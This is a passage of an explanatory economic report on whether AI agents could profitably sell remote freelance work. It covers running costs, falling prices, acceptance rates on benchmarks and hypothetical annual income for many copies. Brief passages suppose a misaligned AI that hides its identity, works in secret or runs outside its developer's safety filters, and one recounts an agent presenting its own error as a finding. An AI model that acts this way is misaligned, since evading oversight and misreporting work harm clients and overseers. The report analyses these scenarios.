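| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 (OpenAI) | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

At the sweet spots, the models' horizons differ by a factor of about 15 and their hourly costs by a factor of 100. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend comes from rising spending per task, and when models first become able to do a day's work, they will initially be too expensive to use for it.

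Ord warns against relying on the highest figures. OpenAI's reasoning models looked strangely expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI, and judging by METR's page, METR seems to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an older model. He would not be surprised if the true costs were several times lower. This caveat applies to o3 and GPT-5, which account for all the figures near or above human pay.

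The method itself probably overstates costs as well. The budget on METR's chart is a cap on what the model may spend on any one task. A model's horizon rises partly because it succeeds at some tasks much longer than the horizon, so the cap has to be high enough to pay for those, yet Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. In METR's data on individual runs, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29, while the chart calls for a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. (The $1.29 leaves out failed attempts, so it is somewhat too low to serve as c.)

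Ryan Greenblatt objected to a different step in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026). He argues that cost should be measured as a share of human cost. A model that spends ten times as much on a task ten times as long is no less competitive, because a person would also charge ten times as much. Greenblatt expects that each model has a range of task lengths over which this share stays low and flat, followed by a range where extra spending achieves little, and that progress has mostly lengthened the flat range. He presents this as a suspicion about 2025, and his graphs use invented data. Ord's hourly cost already corrects for task length, so the two disagree about what the data show. Greenblatt's account fits the individual runs better, at least for software.

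### The price of a fixed ability

Ord compared only models that were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), written partly in reply to him, argues that this misses how quickly an ability gets cheaper after it first appears. The clearest example is from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year (own calculation).

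Epoch estimates that the cost of having AI do a given task falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold each year. Costs fall as smaller models are trained to imitate larger ones, models reach an answer in fewer tokens, and both chips and the software that runs them improve. If costs fell 10-fold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the trend with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on three standard tests, then estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. For models that improved on earlier ones in price or score, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science exam, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining decline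 of about threefold a year to better algorithms.

Their third test, SWE-bench Verified, is the closest to paid work because models must fix problems in real software. It also has the least evidence, with only 13 data points. The central estimate is that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 4.7-fold a year, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may have fallen sharply or risen a little over those months.

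*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026) gives a later and higher estimate of how fast prices fall. The lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The fall slows as an ability ages. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price fell about 66% a quarter when a level of performance was new and 32% after two years, which is equivalent to 75-fold a year slowing to about 5-fold (own calculation). Prices may fall faster than computing costs early on partly because competitors catch up and remove a scarcity premium.

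Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower price decline. Zhu's price index covers all models on sale that have test scores, rather than only the cheapest at each level, and adjusts for their capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the decline came in two months, and the index didn't fall at all over the last seven months.

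A price per token is a poor guide to c if models use ever more tokens, so Zhu also calculated a price per completed task. The August 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that this price had stopped falling because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Zhu withdrew the result in November. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month, so the index could not reflect any change in how many tokens a model used. It also covered only 14 of the 87 models that had at some point been the cheapest way to reach a score in Emberson and Roodman's data. In the revised paper, every interval for the change in the per-task price includes zero, so the price may have fallen or risen.

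| | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cost of reaching a given capability | 5- to 10-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score on three tests | 4.7- to 11.7-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson | Cheapest way to a given score on five tests | 13-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at constant quality | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | List price per completed task | Not established |

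The cheapest-model estimates suit an operator who can switch to the cheapest model that does the job. They also depend on test scores, and Epoch warns that small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on tests and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. For paid work, it therefore seems safer to assume that costs fall about fivefold a year than 13-fold, though the fivefold figure is also extrapolated from test scores.

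### Why the newest ability still gets more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a fixed score on the same tests fell. The two trends are compatible. If a given result becomes ten times cheaper to compute, but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much computing, the new best model costs ten times as much to run as the previous one did.

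Larger tasks, Greenblatt's explanation for some cost increases, cannot explain this one, because the exam questions stayed the same size. The best models did come to cost more per question, but they started from a very low level. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the cost of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond with o3 at about 30 cents a question, far less than a scientist's time would cost. A model can become many times more expensive and still cost less than a person, but not if its cost keeps multiplying year after year.

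Human-level AI will be the newest ability when it arrives. If an hour of its work needs 100 times the computing of an hour that costs $4, c is $400. With pay of $40 an hour, fees of 20% and half the work accepted, the AI covers its costs only once c is below $16, a 25-fold fall. That takes 1.4 years if c falls tenfold each year, 2 years if it falls fivefold, and more than 6 years at the rate in Zhu's index (own calculations). Until then, the copies could do the work but would not earn enough to cover their costs, unless they took only unusually well-paid jobs.

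### Cost per accepted result

So far c has been the cost of an attempt. If a client accepts a share p of attempts, a copy makes 1/p attempts on average for each one accepted, so the computing behind an accepted hour costs

**c ÷ p**

If an hour of AI work costs $4, an accepted hour costs $8 at a 50% acceptance rate and $40 at 10%. The work is profitable if the cost of an accepted hour, c/p, is less than the pay left after fees, k × w. This is the break-even condition from the income equation, rearranged.

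Businesses that buy AI services have arrived at the same ratio. Solovey (2026), in *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token*, an analysis on the website of the cloud company DoiT, divides the cost of an attempt by the success rate, then adds the cost of cleaning up after wrong answers that nobody caught. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* likewise includes employees' time in the cost of a successful task. Published tables of "cost per task" often leave out success rates, cleanup costs and employees' time. MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* (2026) notes that one such table divides spending by the number of tasks attempted, whatever the quality of the results.

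Checking the work can easily cost more than computing it. If a person paid $40 an hour spends six minutes checking each human-equivalent hour of work, that adds $4 to the cost of every attempt, whether or not the work is accepted. In the example, the cost of an accepted hour then doubles from $8 to $16, and cheaper chips don't reduce the added $8. Software that comes with automatic tests largely avoids this expense, but a market report or a set of accounts usually does not. The income equation has no separate term for checking, so a seller who pays for it should add it to c.

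Dividing by p also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable if failures are bad luck, but a model that lacks a skill the job requires will keep failing, and the money spent on retries is lost. Such failures still seem to be common. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

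### What happens as tasks get longer

The acceptance rate depends on the length of the task. In 2025 Ord suggested, from METR's data, that an agent's chance of going wrong is about the same in every minute of a task. Success then decays exponentially, like a radioactive substance. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance on a task of length t is

p = 0.5^(t/h)

A task twice as long as h succeeds 25% of the time, and one four times as long about 6%. The cost of an accepted hour is c × 2^(t/h), so it doubles with every additional h, while a person's hourly pay stays the same. At some length the person becomes cheaper. Setting the two equal gives the longest task that pays:

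t = h × log₂(k × w ÷ c)

If pay after fees is $32 and the running cost is $4, the ratio is 8, so the longest profitable task is three times h. Making the computing ten times cheaper raises this only to 6.3 times h. On this model, better reliability is worth much more than cheaper chips, because doubling h always doubles the length of the longest profitable task.

Gus Hamilton later fitted the same data with a Weibull curve, a more flexible formula in which the risk can change as the task goes on. It adds an exponent, κ:

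p = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

This is Ord's formula when κ = 1. If κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton found κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people, and Ord has accepted that Hamilton is probably right. The table uses κ = 0.7 and c = $4 (own calculations).

| Length of task | Success, constant risk | Cost per accepted hour | Success, falling risk | Cost per accepted hour |
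|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ h | 84% | $4.76 | 77% | $5.20 |
| h | 50% | $8 | 50% | $8 |
| 2h | 25% | $16 | 32% | $12 |
| 4h | 6% | $64 | 16% | $25 |
| 8h | 0.4% | $1,024 | 5% | $78 |

The choice of curve hardly affects the cost of tasks up to about twice h, but at eight times h it changes the cost thirteenfold. The correction also weakens the conclusion about cheap computing. With it, the longest profitable task is 4.8 times h, and a tenfold fall in c almost triples that, to 13.9 times h. However, the curves differ most at lengths where there are very few measurements, and the estimates of κ for single models are uncertain.

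An operator can avoid much of the penalty by dividing a long job into parts. If a job of length 4h consists of four parts that the copy can check separately, it repeats only the part that failed, and the cost of an accepted hour falls back to $8 plus the cost of checking. This requires a check between the parts, because otherwise an error in the first part spoils the other three. Both formulas may overstate the cost of failure, since they include the cost of the whole task for every failed attempt, and a copy that notices its mistake early can stop. They may also understate the cost of longer tasks, because c is fixed in both, while each step of a longer task usually has a longer history to reread.

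### Three values for the running cost

The later calculations use $1, $4 and $40 for c. They are judgments about a plausible range, not the ends of a statistical interval.

**The low estimate is $1 an hour.** In the example of an open model running on owned chips, an hour of work cost $1.31. GPT-5's successful runs on METR's one- to two-hour tasks cost about $1 each, and two of the models Ord examined cost as little as $0.40 per hour of work. The low estimate suits an operator that owns its chips, or a time at least a year after AI reaches human level, when the price has fallen.

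**The middle estimate is $4 an hour.** The DeepSeek example came to $4.29 at list price, and the rented chips came to $2.72. Epoch's range for GPT-5 is $1 to $10, with a geometric mean of about $3. The middle estimate assumes a human-level copy needs about as much computing per hour of work as these models use on tasks they can already do.

**The high figure is $40 an hour.** This is o3's hourly cost at its sweet spot, which Ord thought might be overstated. The DeepSeek example would cost roughly the same if human-level work took ten times the computing. A new model at a top price could reach $40 without the extra computing. For example, the illustrative $5 and $25 model would cost over $60 an hour if it wrote a million tokens in that time.

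For each value, the table shows the share of work that clients must accept for a copy to break even (own calculations). It compares pay of $40 an hour, as in the earlier example, with the $120 an hour that Ord read off METR's chart for a software engineer, and assumes that the seller keeps 80% of the pay.

| Running cost | Break-even acceptance at $40 an hour | Break-even acceptance at $120 an hour |
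|---|---|---|
| $1 | 3% | 1% |
| $4 | 12.5% | 4% |
| $40 | impossible | 42% |

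## What clients pay and how often AI work is accepted

The break-even tables so far used pay of $40 and $120 an hour. Both rates are high for an AI that has to sell its work as an unknown freelancer, and even a low running cost doesn't help if clients reject most of the work.

### What an hour of remote work pays

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose wage figures cover employees, put the median pay of an American software developer at about $64 an hour in May 2024. Benefits make up roughly 30% of what a private-sector worker costs, so the developer's employer spends about $90 an hour (own calculation). The $120 an hour that Ord read off METR's chart is therefore the cost of an engineer who is more expensive than the median.

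Freelance marketplaces pay much less. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 finished freelance projects collected to test AI agents, mostly from people who work through Upwork, a large online marketplace. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. The 358 freelancers the researchers recruited had on average worked 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned $23,364 there, or about $10 an hour. That is less than half the rate for the projects, perhaps because the freelancers offered the researchers some of their better work, or because their averages include the low-paid jobs they started with.

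The world's 3.5 billion or so workers produce about $110 trillion a year. If they work 2,000 hours each and receive a little over half of what they produce, the share the International Labour Organization estimates, they earn roughly $8 an hour on average at market exchange rates. Knowledge workers earn more than the average worker, so a plausible guess for their world average is $10 to $20 an hour.

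| Worker | Pay per hour |
|---|---|
| US software developer, median | $64 |
| US bookkeeping clerk, median | $24 |
| US customer service representative, median | $21 |
| Freelancers, on the Remote Labor Index projects | $22 |
| Freelancers recruited for the index, over their time on Upwork | $10 |
| Average worker worldwide, all occupations | $8 |

(The US figures are for May 2024. The last three rows are own calculations.)

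Work that involves AI doesn't pay noticeably more per hour. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets. According to *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), from the news site MakhanaMornings, fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher than for similar postings, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hired AI-related contracts also involved about 41% more hours. It would be wrong to infer a higher w from the larger budgets, because most of the difference seems to be more work.

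### Why an unknown contractor earns less

Part of the gap between $64 and $22 comes from where people live and what they do. But a contractor the client doesn't know would probably earn less than an equally skilled employee.

Before the work arrives, a client on a freelance marketplace can judge a seller's skill only from a profile and some reviews, while an employer can interview candidates, call their former managers and watch a new employee for months. If good and bad sellers look alike, a client will pay only what an average one is worth, a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970 for used cars. The client will also hesitate to trust a stranger with confidential files or with work where mistakes would be expensive, which rules out much of the best-paid work. Freelance jobs are also open to the whole world, so sellers compete with people whose cost of living is a fraction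 of an American's.

Generative AI may have made a freelancer's good record less valuable. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, studied 2.26 million contracts involving 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' posted hourly rates became more useful. Demand for these kinds of work fell by about 7% and shifted toward cheaper freelancers.

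This helps an AI without a work history because clients care a little less about its missing record, but it also means the AI has to compete on price. A seller with costs of $4 an hour can underbid almost anyone, but each successful low bid lowers w.

The easiest jobs to win are also becoming scarcer. In early 2026, Upwork's management said that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article in a Chinese business publication. Clients who used to pay for a translation or a poster can now get one from a chatbot. Huxiu also reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% over a year, but the average income from each fell by 13%. There are also more sellers. By Upwork's own count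 (2026), 38% of skilled American knowledge workers do some freelance work, up from 28% a year earlier.

A company that sells its own AI openly avoids most of these problems because it can sign contracts, accept liability and show customers what its model has done for others. A misaligned AI that hides what it is would have to accept a contractor's pay, or find a person or company to sell its work.

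### What the seller keeps

The marketplace's commission is the first fee that reduces k, the share of pay left after fees. Fiverr, another large marketplace, keeps 20% of what a freelancer earns. Upwork took a flat 10% until 2025, when it switched to a rate between 0% and 15% that varies by contract. Freelancers on Upwork also pay to apply for jobs, whether or not they win them, and may lose a few percent when they withdraw or convert their earnings.

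The k of 0.8 in the earlier example therefore allows for Fiverr's commission, or for a 10% commission plus about 10% for everything else. It doesn't include payment to a person who lends the AI an identity. If that person took 20% of what was left, k would fall to 0.64. A developer that sells directly to customers avoids marketplace commissions but has to pay salespeople.

### The Remote Labor Index

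The most direct evidence on the acceptance rate, p, is the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released it in October 2025. Freelancers earned $143,991 for its 240 projects, which took them over 6,000 hours. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis.

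Each project includes a written brief, the client's input files and the finished work, all from the professional who did the job. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

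The best agent at the release, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues read about 400 evaluations to see what went wrong. Of the agents' deliverables, 46% were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. Many had several faults. In one case described by Scale AI, the client wanted a different diamond in an existing ring. The agent ignored the photograph it had received and delivered pictures of two new rings that didn't match each other.

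The results have improved quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's score was first published as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of its 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. It would have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the others. Fable 5 ranked first, with 15.80%, on the July 2026 leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

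That is about 38 of the 240 projects. If the 240 are a random sample of similar work, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 21% (95% interval, own calculation).

Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The newer agents could also spend more money, use over 30 professional programs, and work for up to 24 hours on a project. A second agent played a demanding client and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. These changes hardly matter for an estimate of income, since anyone selling AI work would do the same, but they make the trend steeper than better models alone would.

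The leaderboard also lacks several later models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, in about half the time GPT-5.6 Sol took to score 65.7%. Operating software is one of the main weaknesses of agents on the Remote Labor Index, so 15.8% is probably below what the best agents could do by the end of 2026.

### What an attempt earns

The 240 projects were priced at $143,991 in total, or about $600 each. The paper gives an average of $632.60, but the difference is too small to matter here. An agent that succeeds on 15.8% of attempts would earn about $95 per attempt if its successes are of average value. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each attempt.

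| Agent | Accepted | Average pay per attempt | After fees of 20% | Spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $15 | $12 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $38 | $30 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $76 | $150 |

(Pay columns: own calculations, at $600 a project.)

Every agent in the table would lose money if it spent its full cap on every project. The cap is a maximum, though, and the Center for AI Safety chose the caps so that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects. The center hasn't published the average spending. Fable 5 would cover its costs if it spent less than $76 per attempt on average, about half its $150 cap, which is quite possible. Since an average project takes a person at least 25 hours, even the full $150 is at most $6 per human-equivalent hour, close to the middle estimate of $4 for the running cost, c.

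The projects that the first agents completed successfully were worth less than average, contrary to the assumption behind the table. Manus earned $1,720 from its six successes, or $287 each. It succeeded on 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the available money, which is $7 per attempt instead of the $15 in the table. The six agents in the original paper had 25 successes between them, worth an average of $231 (own calculations). If Fable 5's successes were also worth $231 on average, it would earn $37 per attempt instead of $95.

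The income equation multiplies p by w, so p should be the share of the pay that an agent wins, not the share of projects. When an agent succeeds mostly on small jobs, using the share of projects overestimates its income. For Manus, using the 2.5% share of projects would have doubled the estimate.

A seller doesn't have to attempt every project, though. The early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisations that needed only code. Suppose a seller can recognise in advance a group of 60 projects that contains 30 of Fable 5's 38 successes. Attempting only those would raise the acceptance rate to 50% and the average pay per attempt to $300, twice the cap. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that choosing the right jobs could matter more than a better model. Other sellers with the same model would choose the same jobs, which would limit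 the gain.

Selling real work would also differ from the test in other ways. The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and its agents don't have to win their jobs first, as a real seller would. But real clients often ask for changes, which gives the seller a second chance. A client might also accept work slightly worse than a professional's if it cost a quarter as much. A low price can therefore raise p while lowering w, so it is a mistake to combine a cheap seller's acceptance rate with an expensive seller's pay.

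### Why the AI can't yet check its own work

A freelancer who delivered bad work five times out of six would soon lose the account, so a seller with Fable 5's success rate would have to find the one piece in six that is good enough before submitting anything.

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens the agent's work and the professional's in real software and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the average success rate of four older models, 3.3%, but it accepted far too much of newer models' work.

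| | People accepted | Automated judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. According to the Center for AI Safety, it overestimated them because judging such work takes the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. For an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive, AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The judge has to open the 3D model and look at it to notice this.

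If a seller submitted only the work this judge approved, people would accept at most 44% of it from Opus 4.8 and 35% from GPT-5.5, even if the judge approved every good piece (own calculation). This is much better than submitting everything, but most clients would still be dissatisfied. A real seller would probably do worse, because the judge could compare each piece with a professional's finished version, which a seller wouldn't have.

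People can do the checking instead. In the original study, they took an average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation. At $40 an hour, that costs $7.60 per evaluation, or about $48 per accepted project at Fable 5's success rate (own calculation). That is small compared with a $600 project, but the AI is then no longer working alone.

Mazeika and colleagues report that human evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is little evidence of how reliably they recognised the few successes. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time (own calculation). The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex.

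### Longer projects were not harder

In METR's tests, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and Ord's formula for the acceptance rate depends on this. The Remote Labor Index shows no such pattern. Newer models succeed about as often, or slightly more often, on work that took the professional longer.

The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the variety of the work. AI still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or testing a video game. Yet current models need only minutes for some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art or coding. In a test that mixes such jobs, success depends much more on the type of work than on its length.

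Ord's formula may still hold for software, where the Center for AI Safety agrees that longer tasks are harder. Length could also matter within each type of work, because an average over all types can hide its effect. But a success curve measured on programming shouldn't be applied to remote work in general. The flat pattern also makes it more likely that Fable 5's successes were of roughly average value, since longer projects tend to pay more. The $95 figure therefore seems closer to the truth than $37, though no one has published what Fable 5 earned.

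### Tests with higher scores

Other tests have produced much higher rates than the Remote Labor Index. Most of the difference comes from the kind of work they include.

*SWE-Lancer* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, was the first well-known attempt to measure AI work in dollars. It used more than 1,400 software jobs that a single company had posted on Upwork, priced at $1 million in total. In some jobs, the model had to fix a bug or add a feature, and automatic tests checked whether it had succeeded. In others, it had to choose the best of several proposals from freelancers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025, solved 26.2% of the coding jobs in the public part and "earned" about $400,000 on the whole set. However, more than half of the $1 million was for jobs where the model only chose a proposal, and clients don't pay someone the full price of a repair for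 choosing who will do it.

By February 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4% on the public coding jobs. These jobs had been public for a year by then, so later models may have seen some solutions in training. Still, the result suggests that p can be high for a well-described software job that comes with tests. A client who had to judge the work without tests might not accept 81% of it.

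OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compared a model's result with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the person in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

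Later results mostly come from a version run by Artificial Analysis that ranks models against each other. According to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter issue, Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 in this ranking, over 100 points above Fable 5. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons (own calculation). Such a lead can't be converted into an acceptance rate, because both results in a comparison may be unacceptable.

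The gap between 83% on GDPval and 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index is smaller than it looks because the tasks differ. A GDPval task includes the context the model needs and usually ends in one document, while a freelance project may require a working 3D model, several matching images and a video. Mazeika and colleagues see GDPval as evidence that AI can help workers with many tasks, not that it can complete whole projects. Reports and spreadsheets probably have a much higher p than animation, so it matters which jobs a seller takes. But GDPval measures which of two results is better, and a client may reject even the better one.

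### When a good score is still a rejection

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Yet if an employee had submitted the results, Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models did not meet the standard either.

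In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A client without the skill to notice this mistake might well have paid for the report. In the income equation, p refers to acceptance by the customer rather than by an expert, at least until someone discovers the mistake and the customer wants a refund.

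The average score in such a test can't be used as p. A model that meets 65% of the requirements on every task earns nothing if clients want all of them met, and it might then suddenly start earning as it meets the rest. This has already happened for basic charts. Epoch removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates making them.

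AI agents also score low on harder professional work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests them in eleven fields where SemiAnalysis expects AI to earn the most, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scores 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, adds the average spending, which the Remote Labor Index does not include.

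| Model | Score | Average cost per task | Cost per success (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

Each task has a limit of eight hours. A specialist in one of these fields could easily charge $1,000 for a day's work, so even these low success rates might cover the cost of computing if clients paid for successes and didn't penalize failures. In law, every model scored zero, so there would be no income. In finance, only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero. SemiAnalysis thinks safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Those filters might not restrain an AI running outside its developer's control.

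### Agents that run a business

In all of these tests, someone else finds the customer, writes the brief and sets the price. An AI that has to fund itself must also do these tasks. Trials in which agents run small businesses come closest to measuring how well it could do them.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and keep the machine stocked. In the second version, it starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, up from about $5,500 for the best model a few months before. The simulation shows that an agent can follow a plan for a long time without losing track, which earlier models often failed to do. The profit is weak evidence of what an agent could earn in a real business,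 because the designers chose how much the simulated customers would buy.

AI agents have had more trouble with real customers. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to people who argued for them, and lost money. In a second phase, with newer models, better tools and more agents, the shop mostly made a profit. But when the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar shop in its newsroom in late 2025, reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars.

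A freelancer can lose money in the same way, for example by agreeing to endless revisions or accepting a brief that no one could fulfil. The income equation has no term for being cheated, so such losses have to be counted as a lower w or p. These trials are also far too small to support conclusions about millions of copies, and people restocked the shelves and stepped in when things went wrong.

Human help is easy to overlook in other results too. In September 2026, OpenAI said that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). These were research tasks inside OpenAI, where colleagues who know the work are always nearby. If such agents succeeded on 80% of tasks, they would have succeeded alone on fewer than 40%. Some interventions may have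 been small, but a copy working in secret could not have asked anyone for help.

### Values for pay and acceptance

The later calculations use three hourly rates. The lowest, $10, is what the freelancers in the Remote Labor Index had earned over their time on Upwork. The middle rate, $20, is close to the pay for the projects in the index and is the middle estimate for an unknown contractor. The highest, $60, is near an American software developer's salary and suits a company that sells its AI openly. The calculations use 0.8 for k.

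The best measured rate for p on a broad mix of projects is about **15%**, for current systems. A human-level AI would do much better by definition, but its rate would still be below 100%, because clients reject some of skilled people's work too and give unknown sellers fewer second chances. The calculations use **50%** and **80%** for human-level AI, though nobody has measured either rate.

The table shows the acceptance rate at which a copy covers its computing (own calculations).

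| Running cost | $10 an hour | $20 an hour | $60 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 12.5% | 6% | 2% |
| $4 | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| $40 | impossible | impossible | 83% |

At contractor pay of $20 an hour and a running cost of $4 an hour, an agent that succeeds 15% of the time loses money unless it can choose its jobs well. A human-level copy with the same pay and running cost would earn $4 an hour after computing costs if clients accepted half its work, and $8.80 if they accepted 80%. At a running cost of $40 an hour, it would lose money in every case except that of a company that charges $60 an hour and has more than 83% of the work accepted.

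## Annual income at fixed prices, and how uncertain it is

These calculations of yearly income use the income equation with fixed wages and chip prices, so the hundred-millionth copy earns the same hourly pay and costs the same to run as the first. This assumption is reasonable for a thousand copies but not for a hundred million, because that much new labour would push wages down.

Suppose a human-level copy works 2,000 hours a year, like an employee, at $50 an hour. Clients accept 90% of its work, the seller keeps 80% of the pay, computing costs $5 an hour, and every hour finds a buyer. All of these inputs are illustrative. The copy then nets

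0.8 × 0.9 × $50 − $5 = **$31 an hour**

or $62,000 a year.

These inputs suit a company that sells its AI openly. An unknown contractor would do worse, so the table adds a column for a human-level copy working as one, with the middle estimates for pay and running cost and a 50% acceptance rate. The last column uses the same pay but lowers the acceptance rate to the 15% measured for current systems.

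| | Human-level, favourable | Human-level, contractor | 2026 acceptance rate, contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour (w) | $50 | $20 | $20 |
| Acceptance rate (p) | 90% | 50% | 15% |
| Share kept after fees (k) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Running cost per hour (c) | $5 | $4 | $4 |
| Net income per hour | $31 | $4 | −$1.60 |
| One copy, per year | $62,000 | $8,000 | −$3,200 |
| A thousand copies | $62 million | $8 million | −$3.2 million |
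| A million copies | $62 billion | $8 billion | −$3.2 billion |
| A hundred million copies | $6.2 trillion | $800 billion | −$320 billion |

(All own calculations.)

Where the figures are negative, the business would never start, because nobody would run a hundred million copies at a loss. At $50 an hour and a running cost of $5, a copy with 15% acceptance would make a small profit of about $2,000 a year.

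In the favourable case, clients would pay $9 trillion a year for the work of a hundred million copies. That is about 8% of world output, so the $6.2 trillion figure is better read as the result of a multiplication than as a forecast.

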